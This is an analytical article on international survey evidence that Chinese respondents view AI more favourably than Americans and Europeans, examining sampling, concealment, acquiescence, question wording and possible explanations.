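# Chinese Optimism about AI in International Surveys

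## What the surveys asked and what they found

International polls on artificial intelligence have consistently found that people in China view the technology more favourably than people in the United States and most of Europe. The best-known figures come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly online survey that the polling company Ipsos runs in multiple countries. The finding is popularly quoted as 83% of Chinese and 39% of Americans thinking that AI does more good than harm. Some commentators cite these figures to warn that pessimism will make the United States lose its lead in AI. Others cite them to argue that Chinese society will never press for a pause, a deliberate halt, temporary or conditional, to the development of the most capable AI systems.

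David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the warning about gloom at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reported that he took the two figures from research published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI publishes the AI Index, a yearly compendium of data about the field, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025) listed the Chinese figure among its top takeaways. Stanford did not conduct the poll, and the chapter behind that takeaway, *Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025), credits Ipsos. The data come from the 2024 wave of the Monitor, for which Ipsos (2024) interviewed 23,685 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 19 April and 3 May 2024.

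Respondents in that wave agreed or disagreed with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", referred to here as the benefits question. It concerns things people buy and use, and did not mention the future of AI, its most advanced forms or what governments should do about it. In an earlier wave, in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the question came with an equally everyday definition of AI, "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence".

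The popular version also leaves out the people who did not agree. In China, 10% disagreed with the statement. In the United States, 41% disagreed and about a fifth took neither side, so Americans in 2024 were about evenly split rather than hostile. TechRepublic reported that 39% of Americans thought AI would prove more harmful than beneficial, which reverses the finding. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the investment firm BOND, charted only China and the United States, and its description of the sample came from the 2022 wave. The chart omitted Indonesia and Thailand, which Stanford's takeaway had listed alongside China.

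### The 2026 wave

The most recent Ipsos AI Monitor ran from 20 March to 3 April 2026 and surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 each in mainland China and the United States. Ipsos draws respondents from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. Statisticians judge such panels against probability samples, in which nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters try to narrow the difference by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the census on traits such as age and sex. Weighting cannot add people who never joined a panel, and Ipsos cautions that its online samples in mainland China and a number of other countries tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

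The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each of three statements about products and services that use AI. The European columns come from the wave a year earlier, which Ipsos (2025) published in June 2025.

| Products and services using AI… | China, 2026 | United States, 2026 | Germany, 2025 | Great Britain, 2025 | France, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | 49% | 43% | 41% |
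| make me excited | 83% | 33% | 45% | 37% | 40% |
| make me nervous | 40% | 64% | 46% | 61% | 50% |

The European figure does not seem to have changed much since. Malay Mail (2026) reports that 38% of Western Europeans were excited in the 2026 wave. China and the United States were furthest apart on Ipsos's 2026 question about how AI would affect the respondent's national economy, with 77% in China expecting an improvement, compared with 24% in the United States.

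The gap between the countries depends on the item. It is 53 points on the economy, 50 on excitement and 47 on the benefits question, but only 24 on nervousness. Four in ten Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous. Excitement and nervousness are separate statements in the Monitor, so a respondent can agree with both.

For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents in each country, the margin is about 2 points either way on China's 85%, about 3 on America's 38%, and slightly under 4 on the difference between them. The 47-point gap is therefore far larger than sampling error would explain. However, the formula assumes random selection, which online panels don't use, and it doesn't account for errors caused by who joins a panel or how candidly they answer.

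### China's neighbours in the ranking

China ranked first of 32 countries on the benefits question in 2024, but optimism was also high in Indonesia (80%), Thailand (77%), Peru and Mexico (both 70%) and India (62%). A year later, the figure had risen in Thailand, India (to 67%) and Indonesia (to 85%, China's level in 2026), but not in Peru or Mexico. Indonesia contrasts with the United States almost as sharply as China does.

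Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022), the press release for that year's results, did not frame the divide as one between China and the West. Its reading fits India, Indonesia, Peru and Mexico better than it fits Singapore and South Korea, which are rich but scored 73% and 67% on the benefits question in 2025. It also fits less well with Japan, which is rich, Asian and lukewarm. In the 2025 wave, 48% of people surveyed in Japan saw more benefits than drawbacks, 46% were excited and only 29% were nervous, the lowest share of any country.

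At the low end of the ranking, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on the 2026 wave, groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as countries more nervous and less excited than others. It also notes that Americans were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their economy worse. Continental Europe is more mixed, which makes "the West" a loose label for these countries. Italy and Spain both reached 53% on the benefits question in 2025, closer to Argentina's 57% than to Canada's 40%.

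China differs from most other enthusiastic countries in two ways. First, its respondents combine excitement with relatively little nervousness. Thais were almost as excited in 2025 (79%) as Chinese respondents were in 2026, but 58% of them were also nervous, and in India the two shares were equal at 65%. Indonesia, at 80% excited and 43% nervous, is again close to China. Second, Chinese respondents are more optimistic about the economy. Capstick reports that 72% of them expected AI to improve their country's economy in 2024, while the next highest share was 54%, in Indonesia. The two countries were three points apart on that year's benefits question. Any distinctively Chinese optimism therefore shows up more in expectations about national growth than in general opinions of AI products, which are similar across much of Southeast Asia.

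### The series since 2022

Ipsos has asked the benefits question in the same words since its 2022 wave. The Chinese series has holes in it.

| Wave | China | United States | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| 2023 | no published figure | 37% | – |
| 2024 | 83% | 39% | 44 |
| 2025 | about 87%, from Stanford | 42% | about 45 |
| 2026 | 85% | 38% | 47 |

The first row is the most informative. Ipsos did those interviews in November and December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, and 87% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products made their lives easier, against 41% of Americans. The gap was already nearly as large as it is now, so chatbots, the launch of DeepSeek and the recent American quarrels over data centres did not create it.

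If each wave had about 1,000 Chinese respondents, China's rise from 78% to 85% over four years is larger than chance alone would explain. With samples of that size, chance could explain the two-point rise from 2024 to 2026 and, just barely, the American fall from 42% to 38%. Optimism has grown faster in some of the sceptical countries than in China. It rose from 37% in 2022 to 49% in 2025 in Germany, and from 31% to 41% in France.

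Nervousness grew too. In China, the share who said AI products made them nervous rose from 30% in the 2022 wave to 34% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. In the United States, it rose from 52% in 2022 to 64% in 2024 and was 64% again in 2026. The increases over the whole period were similar, at 10 points in China and 12 in the United States, which doesn't fit well with the picture of a calm China and an increasingly frightened America.

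The 2025 figure needs more caution than the others. Ipsos's published report for that year covers 30 countries, and China is not among them. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the corresponding chapter of the next AI Index, does include China, and explains in a footnote that Ipsos provided the Chinese data, which "may not appear in their published reports". The 87% in the table is based on the 9-point rise since 2022 given in that chapter. The chapter also puts the global average on the benefits question at 59%, while Ipsos's own report puts it at 56%. Including China would explain only about one point of that difference, because Ipsos counts every country equally, and adding one country at 87% to thirty that average 56% gives 57%. The remaining two points may have a simple explanation, but until it is known, the 2022, 2024 and 2026 figures are a more reliable basis for a trend.

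### Other polls that include China

The largest comparison outside Ipsos is an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, led by the University of Melbourne with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In China, 92% of respondents accept or approve of AI, 89% expect it to deliver a range of benefits and 68% are willing to trust it, according to the study's Chinese summary, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Although 67% are concerned about negative outcomes, only 10% believe that the risks outweigh the benefits.

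This study is very probably the source of a figure that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used in September 2026. Its short video *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cited an unnamed "recent survey" in which 69% of Chinese people saw AI's benefits as outweighing its risks. Six months earlier, Vivian Wang of the *New York Times* had attributed the same percentage, in nearly the same words, to KPMG's survey of 47 countries, and had given 35% as the American figure. Her passage appears in a blog post, New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). I infer from this match that Xinhua used the KPMG survey. If so, the survey was more than a year old when Xinhua called it recent. Xinhua's source was certainly not the Ipsos Monitor, whose Chinese figure has not been as low as 69% in any wave.

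In surveys conducted within about a year of each other, Ipsos found that 83% or more of Chinese respondents viewed AI favourably, while the Melbourne study found 69%. The share who rejected the favourable view was the same in both: 10% disagreed with the Ipsos statement in 2024, and 10% in the Melbourne study said that risks outweigh benefits. The surveys differed in how many people took neither side, which was 6% for Ipsos and about 21% for Melbourne. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement favourable to AI. The Melbourne study asked about the balance of benefits and risks, and "risks" may well suggest more serious harms than "drawbacks", the word Ipsos used. Some of the 83% seem likely to choose a more guarded answer when the question offers one.

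*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports a smaller poll, taken in April 2024, of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. It found that 80% agreed or strongly agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, while 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. Students at elite universities do not represent the Chinese public, but the favourable share was close to the Ipsos level even though the question asked about society as a whole rather than products and services.

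Chinese respondents are less positive when asked whether they embrace AI than when asked about its benefits. In a 2025 flash poll, the public relations firm Edelman found that 54% of people in China embrace the growing use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. Ipsos puts China at 85% on its benefits question. The 37-point gap between the two countries in the Edelman poll is close to the 34 points in the Melbourne study and narrower than any Ipsos has recorded on the benefits question. In proportion, however, it is the widest of the three, since the Chinese share is more than three times the American one.

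## Who answers, and how freely

The Chinese results in the Ipsos AI Monitor and the Melbourne study come from online survey panels. These results describe China as a whole only if people outside the panels hold similar views and panel members say what they think.

### People outside the panel

Ipsos says its samples in the United States and most of Europe can be taken as representative of adults under 75. Its sample in mainland China leans towards educated and affluent city-dwellers, and Ipsos says their answers reflect the more "connected" segment of the population. The comparison between 85% and 38% is therefore between a better-off part of China and roughly the whole of the United States.

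The risk here is coverage error, which arises when a survey cannot reach part of the population and that part thinks differently from the rest. If *c* is the share of adults for whom the panel can speak, then:

coverage error = (1 − *c*) × (favourable share within the panel's reach − favourable share outside it)

The number of respondents does not appear in this formula, so a poll of 100,000 people from the same panel would have the same coverage error as a poll of 1,000.

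Ipsos states a precision of 3.5 points either way for a poll of 1,000 people, but this does not account for the part of the population the poll misses, because a repeat of the poll would miss the same part. The resulting range of 81.5% to 88.5% applies only to the connected segment.

Weighting only partly corrects an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that adults over 50 with little schooling make up 30% of a country but only 3% of a sample of 1,000. A pollster can raise their share to 30% by giving their answers more weight. But those 30 people are still at ease online and chose to join a survey panel, so they probably like technology more than others of their age and schooling do. There are also only 30 of them, so the margin of error on their answers alone would be about 18 points. Ipsos weights its data but still attaches the warning about China.

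Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by post from a random sample of household addresses, using a file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, according to its *Methodology* (2026). It then weights the answers by education, religion, party, frequency of internet use and past vote, among other traits. About 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active in March 2026, and 87% of the active members in that month's sample took part. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%, so even random selection doesn't guarantee an accurate picture. However, nearly every American adult had some chance of being invited, and Pew can adjust its panel to match the result of an election. China holds no competitive national election that pollsters could use in the same way.

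The Chinese figure is probably too high. Ipsos finds that richer respondents are more positive about AI across the countries in the Monitor, so a sample with too many affluent people should overstate optimism. Ipsos's caution also applies to other countries, so the same bias may be lifting some neighbouring countries in the ranking. The size of the bias is unknown because it depends on the views of people Ipsos did not reach.

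The Melbourne team partly answers this objection. It reports that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, as when young graduates in one country are compared with young graduates in another. This is good evidence that China's lead does not come only from a younger and better educated sample. But the controls cover only people who answered the survey, and matching them on age and education does not remove other differences, such as income or living in a city.

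### Checks from other surveys

Other polls also find Americans negative about AI, so the low American figure is not peculiar to the Ipsos panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys with different wordings and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. In one of these, by Pew, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries in a new Gallup survey where negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones.

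The Chinese side is harder to check, and the largest new source leaves China out. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) presents a Pew survey of 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June. Pew's methodology does not list China among the places surveyed, though Pew asked people in some of those places whether they trusted China to regulate AI. Pew's 25-country survey of 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*, did not include China either.

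Whether Gallup polled in China is less clear. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) gives results from 37 countries, the first part of a much larger study. Gault's article names nine of them, and China is not one, though it could be among the other 28. The full study may yet provide the missing check. According to *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho), Gallup is asking about awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries through its 2026 World Poll.

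### How freely people answer

In its 2026 Monitor, Ipsos shows results from 31 countries but not from China for two questions, one about political video advertisements made with AI and the other about the use of AI for national security. Whatever the reason, nobody can use the Monitor to compare Chinese opinion with opinion elsewhere on these two politics-related subjects.

On the questions they did answer, Chinese respondents may have engaged in preference falsification, which means giving an answer they don't believe because the true one seems risky or unwelcome. Political scientists have tried to measure this in China, mostly in studies of support for the government and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). They mainly use list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without requiring any respondent to reveal it.

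A small example shows how it works:

1. A researcher splits 20 people at random into two groups of ten.
2. The people in one group read three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking". Each person reports how many of the statements he or she agrees with, but not which ones.
3. The people in the other group do the same with a longer list, which has the same three statements and a sensitive one, "I support the government".
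4. Suppose that the answers add up to 15 in the group with three statements and 22 in the group with four. The averages are 1.5 and 2.2.
5. Because chance decided who went into which group, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The difference of 0.7 is then due to the sensitive statement, and the researcher estimates that 70% of people support the government.
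6. If 90% of similar people say yes to a direct question, the estimated concealment is 20 points.

The researcher learns the 70% figure but not which respondents it includes. This protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements or with none, because the count then reveals their answer. The method is also imprecise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 500 people give a margin of error of 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 points either way. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. List experiments can therefore detect large amounts of concealment, but they cannot reliably detect differences of a few points between experiments.

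Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that approval of the Party was above 90% when they asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments. They consider the lower range an upper bound because some people may not trust the anonymity of a list. They advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinions in China. They also estimate that fear of repression discourages about 40% of citizens from joining anti-regime protests.

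Robinson and Tannenberg estimated concealment at 16 to 22 percentage points in their 2018 working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*. In the version published in 2019, they found that the share of people without confidence in the central government was 25 points higher than direct questions indicated. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) found a difference of 28 points on distrust of national leaders. Both teams used online samples, so their respondents probably resemble those of Ipsos more than a national sample would. Robinson and Tannenberg also warn that comparisons of popular support between countries may be systematically biased if people falsify their answers more under one type of regime than another. The same bias could affect a comparison of China with the United States if the subject is sensitive.

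Other studies have found less concealment. Wenfang Tang put a list experiment into the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. The experiment showed only 4 points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did. But it had weaknesses. Some respondents could reveal their views by agreeing with everything or nothing on the list, and the list included claims that someone could verify, such as going to a sports match every week.

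In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) confirmed that people overstate their trust in the central government but found that a majority still trusts it. Hickel gives their estimate as 77% in *Support for government in China*, compared with 66% from Robinson and Tannenberg and 62% from Li, Shi and Zhu. These experiments suggest that people substantially exaggerate their trust, but that most do seem to trust the government. Only the low end of the range in Carter, Carter and Schick puts that majority in doubt.

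*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) looks for self-censorship in the questions that people skip. In many authoritarian countries, respondents skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, which is some evidence against widespread pretence. That evidence is weaker for China, because the study found more self-censorship where the head of government faces no electoral competition, as in China. A frightened respondent may also find it safer to say yes than to skip a question. Far fewer people in China than in the United States avoid taking a side on the benefits question, which could mean that Chinese respondents have firm opinions or that they know which answer is welcome.

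### Whether the political results apply to AI

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on attitudes to AI in China, so it is unknown how often respondents hide their views on the subject. There are good reasons to expect them to do so less than when asked about support for the Party. Disagreeing that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks is a criticism of commercial products, which is very different from opposing the government. Large numbers of Chinese respondents also admitted to worries about AI in both the Monitor and the Melbourne study. People who were afraid to criticise AI would presumably have hidden these worries too.

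The reassurance is weaker for questions about the nation. The Chinese government promotes AI as a source of economic growth, and some people may feel they are expected to be optimistic about it. Any such pressure is likely to be stronger when people are asked whether AI will improve the country's economy than when they are asked about its benefits. The gap with the United States is also widest on the economy question, so the economy would be the best subject for a first list experiment on AI.

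It also matters who conceals their views. Robinson and Tannenberg found self-censorship most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. If the same were true of questions about AI, concealment would be most common among the kinds of people who are plentiful in the Ipsos sample, and the Chinese figure would need a larger correction than one based on a national average. But the evidence from skipped questions suggests that concealment is more common among women, older people, and the lower and middle classes. The two sets of findings match only for women, so there is no sound basis for adjusting the Ipsos figure group by group.

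### A worked correction

The following illustrative calculation shows how large the two errors would have to be to remove the gap between China and the United States. Its inputs are assumptions.

If the panel represents 60% of Chinese adults, 85% of whom are favourable, and only 50% of the remaining adults are favourable, the national figure is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71%. Coverage error would then have inflated the panel's figure by 14 points. If concealment on AI is also as large as Robinson and Tannenberg's published estimate for confidence in the government, the figure falls by another 25 points, to 46%. That is still above the American 38%, but the gap shrinks from 47 points to 8.

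The table varies these assumptions. The panel speaks for 60% of adults in every row.

| Favourable outside the panel | Concealment | Corrected Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 71% |
| 50% | 25 points, among panel members only | 56% |
| 50% | 25 points, among everyone | 46% |
| 50% | 33 points, among everyone | 38% |
| 30% | 25 points, among everyone | 38% |
| 50% | 40 points, among everyone | 31% |

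Under these assumptions, coverage error alone cannot close the gap between China and the United States. If nobody outside the panel were favourable, the national figure would still be 0.6 × 85, or 51%. It would fall to the American level only if the panel also represented less than 45% of adults. For concealment alone to close the gap, it would have to inflate the Chinese figure by 47 points, more than any of the list experiments found when measuring support for the regime itself.

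The two errors together could close the gap. With 25 points of concealment, it closes if only 30% of people outside the panel are favourable, which would make them more negative about AI than Americans are. With 50% favourable outside the panel, it closes at 33 points of concealment. The 40 points in the last row correspond to the lower end of Carter, Carter and Schick's range, and would put China below the United States. That result assumes that Chinese people are as afraid to criticise AI products as they are to oppose the Communist Party, and that Americans hide nothing. The true gap is likely smaller than the one Ipsos reports, given the direction of the sampling bias, but there is currently no direct evidence for the assumptions needed to reduce it to zero.

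## What a favourable answer means

Even if the Ipsos figure for China were exactly right, it would only measure what people think of AI products, and many who think well of them also expect AI to take their jobs.

### Products in use, not advanced AI

The benefits question is one of a set of statements that Ipsos has used for several years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints others. Respondents say whether they have a good understanding of what AI is, whether they know which products use it, and whether such products have changed their daily lives or will do so in the next three to five years. Someone who likes a translation app can agree with all of these statements without having any view on systems more capable than people, who should control them, or how fast companies should build them.

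Pollsters in China have occasionally asked about those subjects. Corvino and Li report that the Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, asked about pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. But the well-known comparisons between countries do not use such questions.

Chinese respondents also sound less relaxed when a question names a particular harm. In 2018, the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, the research arm of a large technology company, surveyed 8,000 people and found that three in four worried about the threat AI posed to their privacy (Soo, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). Neither organisation had an obvious reason to exaggerate the worry.

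### Liking AI and expecting it to take one's job

In the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, 52% of Chinese workers thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, up from 43% in 2024. Only 25% of American workers thought so. Ipsos (2026) also reports that 79% of people in China do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared.

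Many people must belong to both groups. If 85% of a population holds one view and 52% holds another, at least 85 + 52 − 100 = 37% must hold both. Applying this to job loss assumes that workers like AI products about as much as the whole sample does. By the same arithmetic, at least 64% of Chinese respondents see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products while using tools they don't always trust, and at least 23% are both excited and nervous. The American figures for benefits and job loss, 38% and 25%, don't require any overlap.

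Reported trust depends heavily on the wording of the question. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 87% of people in China say they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. People can trust AI and still check its output, so this result is compatible with the 79% in the Ipsos survey, where the question used the word "always".

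Other surveys have found the same mixture of hope and fear. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) found that most Chinese chatbot users were both anxious about jobs and optimistic about earning money through AI. The mixture also appears outside China. In South Korea, 74% of Ipsos's respondents were excited about AI products, but 55% thought AI would make the job market worse and only 14% thought it would improve it.

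The American side of the job comparison is less clear. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of adult internet users in both countries agreed that AI might replace their jobs. "Might" is a much weaker claim than "likely within five years", so the two surveys together suggest that Americans see job loss as possible but Chinese workers more often expect it soon.

### The survey in which few people worried

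Newspapers reported a very different result from a 2026 University College London survey, in which fewer than 10% of people in China worried about their job prospects. The wording explains part of the difference, because Ipsos asked workers how likely they thought an event was, and people can expect an event without worrying about it. Ipsos also found that Chinese respondents were more hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs than about its effect on employment in general. This makes sense if many workers expected to do something else after AI took over their present duties, but it would be strange if half of them expected to become unemployed.

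The law may give some respondents a reason for confidence. Chinese labour arbitration authorities ruled in 2025 that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI, according to openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*.

The choice of respondents matters less. The Ipsos figure is a share of workers, while a survey of the general public would include students and pensioners. If workers made up 60% of such a sample and nobody else worried about job prospects, 10% of the public would be about 17% of workers, still only about a third of 52%.

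The format of the question could make a larger difference. Wei cites Chinese survey data in which 39% of respondents were concerned about AI displacing jobs, while 46% saw losing personal abilities through overuse as a risk. If each person could name only one main worry, far fewer might choose jobs. A figure under 10% is easy to believe as the share of people who put jobs first, but it conflicts with much of the other evidence from China if it means the share who worry about jobs at all. For example, Zhou (2026), in *Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI*, reports that around 80% of better-off Chinese parents were concerned about AI's effect on their children's employment. However, Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* reports a result similar to the London one, describing young people as more interested in how to profit from the technology than in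 its risks.

Worry and expectation can move in opposite directions. In Wei's figures, worry fell from 60.5% to 39%, while the share of Chinese workers in the Monitor who expected replacement was rising. Worry appears to have grown since then. *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (Wong, 2026) reported in October that anxiety over automation was overtaking environmental concerns.

Coverage of the London survey contrasted China with Britain, where seven in ten people are worried. That figure, from King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, is for worry about AI's economic impacts in general. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that 38% of Britons were very or somewhat worried about their own job being replaced. Using that figure, the gap between China and Britain is around 30 points rather than 60.

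### Acquiescence and translation

The benefits question is a statement to agree or disagree with, so anyone who agrees with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence, will count as an optimist.

Research on response styles does not clearly show whether they raise or lower China's figure relative to that of the United States. Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research*, compared 26 countries and found more acquiescence in collectivist societies. China is usually counted among these, so acquiescence would inflate its figure. But Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than North American students did, which would lower agreement. The study also found that these differences in style were small and generally did not change the comparison between countries.

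The Monitor allows a rough check for habitual agreement because it has separate questions about excitement and nervousness. Habitual agreement raises the share of people reporting each feeling, and therefore the sum of the two shares. The table uses the 2026 figures.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Sum | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 142 | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 138 | +16 |
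| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | 124 | +18 |
| China | 83% | 40% | 123 | +43 |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 119 | +3 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | 105 | −25 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | 103 | −31 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 97 | −31 |

China's sum is 26 points higher than America's, which is consistent with some extra acquiescence, although people can also be sincerely excited and nervous at once. The last column, which subtracts one share from the other, is more useful because people who agree with both statements add equally to each share and so cancel out. China and the United States are 74 points apart on this measure.

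Only 40% of Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, so at most 40% of the sample can be people who agree with every statement, which limits how much acquiescence could matter. If all of those 40% did agree with everything, removing them would leave 45 favourable respondents out of 60, or 75%. The gap with an uncorrected American figure of 38% would shrink from 47 points to 37. If only 10% agreed with everything, the Chinese figure would be (85 − 10)/90, or about 83%.

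The Melbourne study supports the same conclusion, since its 34-point gap did not depend on agreement with a favourable statement. A pollster could test for acquiescence directly by giving a random half of each country's sample the opposite statement, that AI products have more drawbacks than benefits. None of this would identify people who agree only with favourable statements because they think praise is expected. That behaviour is closer to the concealment that list experiments try to measure.

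Translation can change what an answer means. Reportedly, 78% of Chinese respondents are comfortable with AI "targeting disinformation campaigns". In English, this could mean fighting such campaigns or directing them at chosen audiences. A Chinese translator would probably have to choose between the two, using *daji* ("to strike at") for the first meaning or *dingxiang* ("directed at a chosen group") for the second. Until the Chinese wording is known, the figure can't be used as evidence that respondents support either an ordinary safety measure or something most people would find alarming.

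The benefits question is less sensitive to translation. Its natural Chinese equivalent is the set phrase *li da yu bi*, "the benefits outweigh the harms". *Bi* covers serious harms as well as minor drawbacks, so if Ipsos used this phrase, its Chinese respondents were agreeing to a slightly stronger statement than the English one. That would make their optimism more impressive.

### Why people might answer favourably

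In a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Zilan Qian traces China's enthusiasm for AI partly to the layoffs of the 1990s. The government was restructuring state enterprises under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency", and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The losses were concentrated in the northeast. They were especially severe because the work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

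Over the same period, other people were becoming rich. The economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Qian argues that people attributed these diverging fortunes to individual effort, and that the state encouraged this view by describing economic change as inevitable. The result was what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. That opportunity was once learning English, and later learning to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw.

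On this account, a person may call AI beneficial because it stands for the future, not because they have much use for it, as many Chinese people did with English. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, but argues that the polls cannot separate it from the fear of being left behind. The job figures fit this reading well, as do the comments of a worried designer quoted in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), who saw continually improving one's AI skills as "the only way".

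The argument explains the answers on benefits better than those on excitement. A frightened person might well agree that AI is beneficial, but 83% also said that AI products excited them. The argument is also hard to test. Qian thinks the mentality has spread from the northeast to all classes and regions, so families that went through the layoffs need not answer differently from others. Indonesians, who did not live through China's layoffs, are about as favourable as Chinese respondents.

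Rising living standards can explain optimism in more countries, including India and Indonesia. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) quotes the writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying above her apartment. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. People who have seen technology improve their lives this quickly have good reason to expect further improvement. However, rising living standards do little to explain why Thais and Indians are so much more nervous than Chinese respondents.

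Some of the most direct evidence for why people answer favourably concerns useful applications. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, popular apps have AI assistants built in, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. *Little to Lose*, a study of automation in Chinese manufacturing, found that practical improvements such as less monotonous work shaped workers' attitudes. It also found that local workers, who are better protected by labour regulations, worried more about displacement than migrants did. Low worry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people feel secure, because some may have less to lose. Bai Guo, a professor in Shanghai, told the New York Times that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote to consumers, but this is difficult to reconcile with the 52% of workers who expect to be replaced within five years.

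The state has promoted AI heavily. A government plan aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and that state media have compared taxi drivers' fears to the Luddite movement. These efforts could explain why Chinese respondents stand out most on questions about the national economy. But promotion does not always work. In January 2026, state media remade a famous 1999 pop song as "New Bot", which Qian reports was not a hit.

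Another explanation is that people worry less about AI because they trust the state to supervise it. Xinhua lists legal safeguards among the possible reasons for Chinese optimism, and some parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit harmful ones. The rush to install OpenClaw counts against this explanation, since people installed it despite several official warnings about its security.

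These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different answers to questions that the headline polls do not ask.

| Explanation | What a pollster could ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being left behind | Would you still want AI tools if none of your competitors had them? | Many favourable respondents say no |
| Rising living standards | How has your household's standard of living changed in 20 years? | Those whose lives improved most are the most favourable |
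| Useful applications | What did AI do for you last week? | Favourable respondents name far more uses than others |
| State promotion | The benefits question, after a random half read about a robotaxi crash | Approval falls sharply in that half |
| Trust in state control | Would you use this product if no regulator had checked it? | Many favourable respondents say no |

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a survey of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, comes close to testing whether approval of AI is linked to trust in the state. Its questionnaire includes the statement that officials are trustworthy in dealing with the challenges of AI, and researchers could check whether people who agree with it are also more favourable to AI. But the government items are all worded positively, so people who tend to agree with any statement would make the two appear linked even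 if they were not. The items are also directly about the Party, the subject on which people are most likely to fear answering honestly. Asking about a particular product, with and without an official safety check, would largely avoid both problems.

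## Whether the polls show that China will not press for a pause

Politicians and commentators mostly use the optimism figures to warn against restraint in the West, and few say outright that Chinese society will never press for a pause. According to Bove, Sacks directed his Davos warning at American state laws on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) concluded more mildly from Edelman's figures that Chinese enthusiasm "could give Beijing an edge".

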